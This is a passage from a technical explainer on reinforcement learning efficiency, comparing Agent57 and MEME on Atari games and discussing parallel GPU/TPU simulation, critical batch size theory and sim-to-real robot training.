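| Mean | 4,766% | 5,462% | 3,422% | 4,622% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,358% | 1,360% | 1,936% | 2,382% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 93% | 64% | 50% | 0% |

(Kapturowski and colleagues give lower averages for MuZero, including the median of 2,041% mentioned earlier, but the same count of 51 games.)

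MuZero had the highest mean and median scores but fell below the human reference score on six games. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, almost zero on Venture, and far worse than random play on Skiing. The other two were Private Eye and Solaris.

The column for R2D2 with a bandit covers an agent with no intrinsic reward. This agent passed the reference on every game except Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, and its mean and median scores were higher than Agent57's. Intrinsic reward was therefore needed for only three of the 57 games, and it probably lowered Agent57's scores on many of the others by taking up playing time and network capacity.

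### Why Skiing took longest

In Skiing, the player races downhill through a series of gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the final time. The only reward is a penalty at the end, proportional to the time taken. The difficulty is working out which of hundreds of earlier moves caused a bad time. Exploration is not the problem, because every run finishes with a score.

An agent with too short a horizon can learn to put off the finish, because discounting shrinks later penalties more. Suppose a good run takes 600 steps and ends with a penalty of 4,000, while a slow run takes 1,200 steps and ends with 8,000. With γ = 0.997, the penalties, discounted to the start, are about 660 and 220, so the slow run looks better. With γ = 0.9999, they are about 3,770 and 7,100, and the fast run correctly looks better. A learned preference for slow runs may be why NGU and MuZero scored below random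 play.

The longer horizon increases the variance of the return, which then depends on nearly everything that happens in the run. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attribute Agent57's slow progress to this extra variance, which has to average out over many more runs. A fixed γ of 0.9999 brought R2D2 close to the human reference on Skiing but made training very unstable across the full set of games.

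The human reference score in Skiing is also close to the best possible score. Agent57's average of −4,203 is 101% on the human-normalised scale, and its runs varied by several times its margin over the human score. The researchers also report the best point on the averaged training curve instead of the last one. If the human tester had scored slightly lower, the figure would have been much smaller than 78 billion frames, so it is a poor guide to how much experience Agent57 needed in general.

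### MEME: the same exploration with less experience

Kapturowski and colleagues started from Agent57 and looked for whatever slowed its learning. Their agent, MEME, keeps the intrinsic reward, the family of policies (now 16) and the bandit. It passed the human reference on all 57 games within 390 million frames. The main changes were to training:

- **Current targets.** Agent57 computes its targets with an older copy of the network, which it refreshes every 1,500 updates, or about every five minutes. MEME uses the current network, so news of a reward can spread much faster.
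- **A limit on drift.** To keep those targets stable, MEME skips an update if the current estimate is already far from the older copy's and the update would move it farther. If the older copy gives 10, the allowed distance is 2 and the current estimate is 13, MEME ignores a target of 15 but accepts a target of 11.
- **Longer returns.** Agent57 uses Retrace, which often cuts returns short. MEME mostly keeps going if the action's estimated value was within about 1% of the best one.
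- **Training every policy.** Agent57 trains only the policy that played a sequence. MEME gives half of the weight to that policy and spreads the other half over all 16.
- **Scaled errors.** MEME divides each policy's errors by their typical size, so that policies with large values do not dominate the shared network.
- **A deeper, shared network.** The two value estimates now share most of their layers, and MEME trains them on the error in their total.
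- **A steadier policy.** When two actions have nearly equal values, each update can change which one is best. MEME trains an extra output to imitate the best action over many updates, and uses it to choose actions and compute targets.
- **More replay.** The learner draws each stored sequence six times on average, more often than Agent57 does.

The researchers removed these changes in turn on eight games and measured the area under the learning curve, which increases with both learning speed and final score. Performance fell most when they went back to the older targets or removed the limit on drift. This fits the earlier corridor example, where a target network slowed the spread of a reward. Scaling the errors helped least, perhaps because the limit on drift already prevents some of the same problems.

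Increasing replay from three uses per sequence to six helped considerably, but increasing it to ten brought only moderate gains on a few games and slowed training.

Tests of MEME also change how the random coin result should be interpreted. In one, a single output estimating the total value did about as well as separate outputs for the two rewards. Agent57's separate networks seem to have been a fix for unstable training, and they became unnecessary once other changes made training stable.

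MEME does not need Atari games to be predictable. When the emulator sometimes repeated the previous action, as Machado and colleagues recommend, MEME still passed the reference on all 57 games, after 505 million frames.

### How much of Agent57's experience was avoidable?

The 200-fold overall saving hides large differences between games:

| | Agent57's frames divided by MEME's | Share of Agent57's frames saved |
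|---|---|---|
| Smallest saving (Road Runner) | 9 | 89% |
| Median game | 35 | 97% |
| Mean over 57 games | 63 | – |
| Largest saving (Skiing) | 721 | 99.9% |

MEME therefore passed the reference on Skiing after about 108 million frames, or three weeks of play. After a billion frames it scored −3,273, almost exactly the best possible. The last games it passed were Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, where an agent may play very many episodes before finding anything useful. Even there, a similar intrinsic reward worked with far less play than Agent57 had, so the difficulty of exploring these games cannot explain most of the frames Agent57 used.

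Part of the waste came from collecting data faster than the learner could use it. Agent57's actors each took about 260 environment steps a second, while its one learner made five updates a second, each on 64 sequences of 160 steps. The learner therefore used each decision about 0.8 times on average if those environment steps are decisions, or about three times if they are frames. MEME used each decision 12 times, because each decision appears in two overlapping sequences. After a billion frames, Agent57 had made at most about 75,000 updates and scored above the human reference on only about a third of the games.

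Extra replay can't explain all of the 35-fold saving on the median game, though. Both agents train on the same number of steps per update, so MEME's 4 to 16 times as much reuse would cut the frames by roughly the same factor if repeated data were as good as new data. At these speeds, MEME needed about 2 to 9 times fewer updates on the median game, so it learned more from each one. On Road Runner, extra replay could account for most or all of the ninefold saving.

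MEME also took less time to train. Its 64 actors collected about 13,000 frames a second, so 390 million frames took about eight hours. The same calculation gives between three and 14 days for Agent57's 78 billion frames, depending on what counts as a step. But Agent57's learner ran on one GPU, while MEME used several of Google's newer TPU chips, so these times don't show which agent used less computation.

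The savings may somewhat overstate MEME's efficiency, because it was tuned on eight games that included Skiing, Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge, which are among the games that determine when an agent has passed all 57.

Agent57's later frames were still useful, since many of them raised scores that had already passed the reference. Its median score was 1,933% after 90 billion frames, while MEME's was 1,185% after a billion. On Beam Rider, Agent57 reached about 284,000 points and MEME only 52,000. On Pitfall!, MEME was well ahead, with about 47,000 points to 14,000. At least 89% of the frames were avoidable on every game if the aim was to match the human tester, but MEME's results do not show that an agent could reach all of Agent57's highest scores with so few frames.

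## Faster simulation, larger batches and the limits of parallel experience

Earlier systems had run much faster than MEME's 13,000 frames a second. A single server trained on 100,000 Atari frames a second in 2018, and a cluster of Google's TPU chips reached 43 million in 2021. At such speeds, a designer can easily collect more experience than the learner can use well.

A simple training program does only one of three jobs at a time: simulating the environment, choosing actions with the network or updating the network (*SRL*, 2023). Faster designs overlap these jobs or move them to hardware that suits them better.

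### Eight GPUs in one server

IMPALA's actors chose their actions on CPUs. In *Accelerated Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke and Abbeel (2018) used GPUs both to choose actions and for training, on one server with eight P100 GPUs and 40 CPU cores. Each core ran several games in turn, so that slow and fast steps partly evened out. Stooke and Abbeel also split the games into two groups, and the GPUs chose actions for one group while the other ran.

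Batched A2C finished 200 million Atari frames in 35 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 3.8 hours on one. PPO learned Pong in four minutes. Distributional DQN finished 200 million frames in 1.8 hours instead of the usual ten days.

Much of distributional DQN's speed came from larger batches. The learner still used each transition eight times on average, as in the original DQN, but it drew 2,048 transitions per update instead of 32, so it made 64 times fewer updates. Its median score over 49 games was 290%, compared with a published 210% for batches of 32, although its mean was somewhat lower. Rainbow did worse on some games once the batch exceeded 512, and plain DQN became hard to tune.

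Running hundreds of games at once also caused some early failures. The games all began in similar states, so the first batches made large, poorly informed changes to the network. Playing a random number of random moves in each game before training fixed this.

### Keeping the network in one place

SEED RL, a 2019 system, spreads a similar idea over many machines. *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an overview of such systems, explains that each of IMPALA's actor machines has to run the network as well as the game, on processors that are slow at running the network. SEED RL keeps the network on the learner's GPU or TPU. An actor sends its observation to the learner and gets an action back, much as in GA3C. The learner no longer has to send out its weights, but every step now requires communication between machines, so SEED RL needs very fast connections.

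A later survey with the same title, *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reports that SEED RL cut costs by 40% to 80%. That advantage may not hold in small set-ups. Liu and colleagues compared SEED RL with their own synchronous system on a football simulator, giving each 16 games and one GPU. SEED RL ran at 609 steps a second and theirs at 829. After 20 million steps, SEED RL's agent won by 1.5 goals on average and theirs by 3.55.

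In *Podracer architectures for scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, Kroiss and colleagues (2021) put acting and learning back on one machine. Their Atari design, Sebulba, runs the games on an ordinary processor and divides eight TPU cores between choosing actions and training. Training on 200 million frames took about an hour and cost $2.88 at the time. With 2,048 cores, Sebulba processed 43 million frames a second and learned Pong in less than a minute.

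A minute at that speed is up to 2.6 billion frames, or 16 months of play. Stooke and Abbeel's four-minute run of Pong used roughly 12 million frames, judging by the speed they report for PPO. Finishing about four times sooner may therefore have taken up to 200 times as much experience, though the two runs used different algorithms. Hessel and colleagues warn that simply enlarging the batches can greatly reduce data efficiency. When data mattered more than time, they used the TPUs' capacity for a larger network instead, which significantly improved data efficiency at no extra cost.

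### Simulating on the same chip

Sebulba still passes every screen from the CPU to a TPU and every action back. Another design in the Podracer paper, Anakin, avoids this by running the environment on the TPU too, so that simulation, action choice and updates form a single program. With small networks and simple grid worlds, it ran five million steps a second on eight TPU cores. But Anakin only works with environments written in a form the TPU can run, which rules out the Atari emulator.

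*Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) introduced a physics simulator for robots that runs entirely on one GPU. In the simplest arrangement, a 64-core processor runs up to 128 simulated robots at a time, whereas a GPU can run tens of thousands. An earlier GPU simulator copied the robots' state to the main processor to compute observations and rewards, then copied the results back. Isaac Gym keeps the state on the GPU and computes observations and rewards there. On one A100 GPU, a four-legged "ant" learned to run after 20 seconds of training and a humanoid after four minutes.

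Makoviychuk and colleagues report a general speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times, but their most direct comparison found a smaller one. OpenAI had trained a simulated robot hand to turn a cube, using 6,144 processor cores and eight GPUs. With a network without memory, Isaac Gym took about one hour instead of 30 to match OpenAI's result of 20 successful turns in a row. With a recurrent network, it took about six hours instead of 17 to match a result of 37 turns. The larger saving was in hardware, since Isaac Gym needed only one GPU.

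### Q-learning with thousands of environments

PPO became the standard algorithm for these simulators, which generate new data so quickly that discarding it hardly matters. Q-learning can also benefit from parallel environments. Parallel Q-Network (PQN), which Gallici and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses no replay buffer because its many simultaneous games already provide varied batches. It also replaces the target network with layer normalisation. Without a replay buffer, though, it can't keep learning from old experience.

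*FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) keeps the replay buffer but stores it on the GPU. TD3 is a relative of SAC whose policy outputs one definite action for each state, with random noise added for exploration. FastTD3 learned a range of HumanoidBench tasks in under three hours on one A100, while earlier algorithms had failed at many tasks in that benchmark after 48 hours.

FastTD3 typically makes two to eight updates for every 128 to 4,096 steps, and each update draws 32,768 transitions. With two updates per 4,096 steps, the replay ratio is only 0.0005, yet the learner uses each transition 16 times on average, twice as often as DQN. Replay ratios are therefore misleading when batch sizes differ this much. FastTD3 also needed neither resets nor normalisation layers, which suggests that reusing transitions many times does less harm when batches are large and varied.

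In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (December 2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained humanoid robots to walk on rough ground while being pushed repeatedly. Training took 15 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, with thousands of simulated robots. The policies also worked on real robots. FastTD3 and FastSAC, a similar version of SAC, both learned significantly faster than PPO. To teach robots to copy human movements, including a dance of over two minutes, the researchers used four L40S GPUs and 16,384 environments.

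With FastTD3, reusing experience through more updates per step saved samples but lengthened training. In the humanoid study, more updates usually shortened training. This is probably because the simulator was often the bottleneck on rough ground, so learning more from each step also saved time.

Training on simpler tasks can now take less than a minute. In *FlashNav*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained robots to steer around obstacles in a two-dimensional simulator. Training policies good enough for four real robots took 30 to 50 seconds on average on one RTX 5090. Each robot then reached its goal in all five trials in a room with fixed obstacles. FlashNav ran at only about 9,000 steps a second during training, far below the hundreds of thousands that Isaac Gym can simulate, but it finished quickly because it needed only 260,000 to 430,000 steps.

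| System | Year | Hardware | Environments | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stooke and Abbeel's A2C | 2018 | 8 P100 GPUs, 40 cores | 128 | 35 minutes for 200 million Atari frames |
| Sebulba | 2021 | 8 TPU cores | – | 1 hour for 200 million Atari frames |
| Isaac Gym with PPO | 2021 | 1 A100 GPU | Thousands | 4 minutes for a simulated humanoid |
| FastTD3 | 2025 | 1 A100 GPU, 16 cores | 128 or more | Under 3 hours for HumanoidBench tasks |
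| FastSAC and FastTD3 | 2025 | 1 RTX 4090 GPU | Thousands | 15 minutes for humanoids on rough ground |
| FlashNav | 2026 | 1 RTX 5090 GPU | Up to 1,024 | 30 to 50 seconds for navigation |

Off-policy methods don't always perform better in this setting. In *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained single policies on sets of 10 or 50 manipulation tasks in Isaac Gym. PPO and GRPO reached much higher success rates than SAC in much less time. Careful tuning may explain part of the disagreement, because FastSAC was also unstable until Seo and colleagues added layer normalisation and changed its exploration settings. Learning many tasks with one network may also be harder for methods that rely on value estimates.

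### Gradient noise and the critical batch size

More environments usually mean larger batches, and larger batches eventually stop helping. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out roughly where. Suppose G is the true gradient, the one an infinite batch would give. A single sample gives G plus noise, and averaging over B independent samples divides the variance of that noise by B. If the learner takes a step of size ε, the loss changes on average by about

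−ε |G|² + ½ ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the loss from overshooting, where H describes how the slope curves and Σ is the covariance of the noise in one sample. Noise makes overshooting worse, so a small batch requires a small step. With the best step size, the improvement is

ΔL = ΔLₘₐₓ / (1 + N/B), with N = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

N is the *gradient noise scale*. If the curvature is the same in every direction, N is the variance of the noise in one sample divided by |G|². Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per update when B is much smaller than N, but does almost nothing when B is much larger, because the gradient estimate is already accurate.

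Suppose N is 10,000. With 100 samples, the noise in the average is ten times as large as the gradient. With 10,000 they are equal, and with a million the noise is a tenth of the gradient. Going from 10,000 samples to a million takes 100 times as many samples but at most doubles the progress.

Over a whole training run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of updates S and the number of samples E:

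(S/Sₘᵢₙ − 1)(E/Eₘᵢₙ − 1) = 1

Sₘᵢₙ is the number of updates needed with enormous batches, and Eₘᵢₙ is the number of samples needed with tiny ones. The *critical batch size* is Eₘᵢₙ/Sₘᵢₙ. If a task needs at least 10,000 updates and at least 100 million samples, its critical batch size is 10,000:

| Batch size | Updates | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 110,000 | 110 million |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 200 million |
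| 100,000 | 11,000 | 1.1 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 10,100 | 10.1 billion |

Increasing the batch size from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the number of updates by a factor of 5.5 and requires 1.8 times as much data. Increasing it from 10,000 to 100,000 cuts updates by a factor of only 1.8 and requires 5.5 times as much data. At the critical batch size, here 10,000, training needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum amount of data.

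McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula by training the same networks at many batch sizes and tuning the learning rate for each. For A2C on seven Atari games, the results generally followed the predicted curve. Across tasks, the noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, which is useful because critical batch sizes ranged from 20 to over ten million.

The critical batch size typically grows at least tenfold during training, because the true gradient shrinks as the network improves while the noise stays about the same. A batch size that wastes most of its data early in training may therefore be right later. McCandlish and colleagues also expect the critical size to be larger when rewards are rare or episodes are long.

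The largest critical batch size was for OpenAI Five, an agent that plays the five-against-five battle game Dota 2. Its training used tens of thousands of parallel games and batches of over a million steps, while the noise scale was at least ten million. If that is also the critical batch size, a batch of one million needs only 10% more data than the minimum, but 11 times the minimum number of updates. Parallel play on that scale therefore probably wasted little data. McCandlish and colleagues could not check this by varying the batch size, because the experiment would have cost too much.

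### What happens as environments are added

Stooke and Abbeel had seen the same limit in another way. They trained A2C with 16 to 512 games, and so with batches of 80 to 2,560 steps. Scores after the same number of steps were mostly unchanged, but the largest runs learned somewhat less from each step. To find out why, they compared the gradient from each full batch with the gradient from half of it. In small batches the similarity was about 0.71, the value to expect if the two halves are almost pure noise and have nothing in common. With 256 games it was significantly higher, so the second half partly repeated what the first had already shown. (By McCandlish and colleagues' formula, the similarity would be about 0.82 when the batch equals the noise scale.)

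Large batches might also hurt because the agent plays with fewer versions of its network, and so explores less. Stooke and Abbeel tested this on Breakout with a second DQN that trained only on the first one's replay buffer. When the first DQN used batches of 2,048 and the second used batches of 64, the second kept up. When the sizes were swapped, the second failed to learn at all, although its data came from the better learner. So the shortage of updates seems to have mattered more than any lack of exploration, at least in Breakout.

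A designer can add environments without enlarging the batch by running each one for fewer steps before updating. In *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared PPO using 8 environments for 128 steps each with PPO using 128 environments for 8 steps each. Both give batches of 1,024. After both agents had trained for 100 million steps in total on ten Atari games, the one with 128 environments scored higher.

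The critical batch size cannot explain this result, because the batches were the same size. Its formula assumes independent samples, but steps from one game are far from independent. Suppose eight neighbouring steps have an average correlation of 0.9, and 128 steps of one game have an average correlation of 0.2. The earlier formula for correlated steps then gives about 39 independent samples for 8 games of 128 steps, and about 140 for 128 games of 8 steps.

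Mayor and colleagues also let the batch grow while keeping the total number of steps fixed. Adding environments helped more than lengthening each stretch of play. PPO normally trains on each batch four times. Reusing each batch eight times lowered the scores, but doubling the number of environments completely made up for the loss. With more environments, the networks had fewer dormant neurons and smaller weights, both signs of better plasticity.

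An older experiment by Stooke and Abbeel gives some reason for caution. They also varied the number of parallel copies of each game while keeping PPO's batch at 2,048 steps. Across 49 games, going from 8 copies to 128 raised the mean score from 280% to 980% but lowered the median from 120% to 97%, because scores rose enormously in a few games but not in the typical one. The benefit may take time to appear, since their runs were a quarter as long as those of Mayor and colleagues, or it may depend on the choice of games.

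Short stretches of play between updates can also cause problems. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, trained simulated robots to reach goals while keeping a cost below 25 per episode. They ran 2,000 environments for only ten steps between updates. When all the environments started together, each batch covered a narrow slice of the episode, and most updates had no finished episode from which to measure the cost. The average costs on two tasks were 55 and 66. Starting the environments at different points and estimating the cost from the short stretches reduced these averages to about 27 and 29. Adding a safety margin then brought them below the limit.

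Even so, Lim and Yoo's agents generally earned less reward on those tasks after the same number of steps than agents that used a few environments and complete episodes, though they did much better after the same amount of time. On a four-legged robot, runs with 8,000 environments ended with more reward than the ordinary set-up.

PPO's performance seems to reach a ceiling in very large simulations. A 2024 study by Singla and colleagues, cited by both Joshi and colleagues and Mayor and colleagues, found that adding environments beyond some point no longer improved performance. If thousands of copies follow the same policy from similar starting points, much of the data they collect is redundant. Singla and colleagues' method, SAPG, divides the environments among several policies and combines their data using importance weights.

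### When parallel actors save samples

Parallel actors reduce the number of samples needed when one stream of play makes poor training data, as it does for an on-policy learner with only a few games. Mayor and colleagues' results suggest that such data damages the network as well as slowing learning, so running more games in parallel helps even if the total amount of play stays the same. Methods without a replay buffer benefit most, but an off-policy learner can also need fewer samples if its actors explore in different ways, as Ape-X's did.

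Once the data is varied, adding actors mostly shortens training time. Below the critical batch size, doubling the number of parallel games nearly doubles the progress per update, and the agent reaches the same score after about the same total number of game steps. Blind search behaves the same way. In the game with 20 choices and one rewarded path, a thousand copies find the reward about a thousand times sooner than one copy, but they still play about a million episodes in total.

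Above the critical batch size, extra actors waste samples, though this can still be worthwhile if simulation is cheap enough. Take the earlier example, and suppose an update takes 0.05 seconds at either batch size, with more GPUs for the larger one:

| | Batch of 10,000 | Batch of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for all updates | 17 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Simulation at 10,000 samples a second | 5.6 hours | 31 hours |
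| Simulation at 10 million samples a second | 20 seconds | 110 seconds |

With the slow simulator, the larger batch makes training take more than five times as long. With the fast one, it cuts the total from 17 minutes to 11 but uses 900 million more samples. Collecting that many extra samples on a real robot would be impractical, but a GPU simulator generates them in a minute and a half.

Samples also go to waste when the learner cannot keep up. In FlashNav, increasing the number of environments from 64 to 1,024 made the simulator alone 4 to 8 times faster but training only 1.7 times faster, because the GPU also had to run and update the networks. Agent57 had the same problem on a larger scale. When the learner is already busy, improving its updates helps more than adding actors.

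### Without a fast simulator

A robot that makes 50 decisions a second would have to run continuously for 25 days to collect the 110 million samples the example needs with a batch of 1,000. With a batch of 100,000, it would take 255 days. Small batches and many updates per step make sense for such a robot, even if they leave the processors partly idle, because extra computation is easier to obtain than extra experience. PPO is a poor fit because it needs so much experience.

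The other option is to build an approximate simulator and hope that the policy transfers. Makoviychuk and colleagues transferred policies from Isaac Gym to a real four-legged robot and a three-fingered hand. Designers usually vary the friction, masses and delays in the simulation so that the policy does not depend on exact values. Seo and colleagues note in the humanoid study that this variation makes exploration harder and reduces sample efficiency, so the agent needs more simulated experience.

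The first policy often fails on the real robot because the simulator got something wrong. With 15-minute training runs, the designer can correct the simulator and retrain many times a day. The simulator doesn't have to be fully realistic. FlashNav models only speed, acceleration and collisions on a flat map, and that was enough for its robots to cross a cluttered room. In simulation, though, they reached the goal only about 91% of the time on a map they had not trained on.

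Training in a simplified copy of the environment works less well when the original is complicated software or depends on how people react. For example, a simplified copy of the football game in which Sestini and colleagues trained their goalkeeper would probably have lost much of the behaviour the goalkeeper had to learn.
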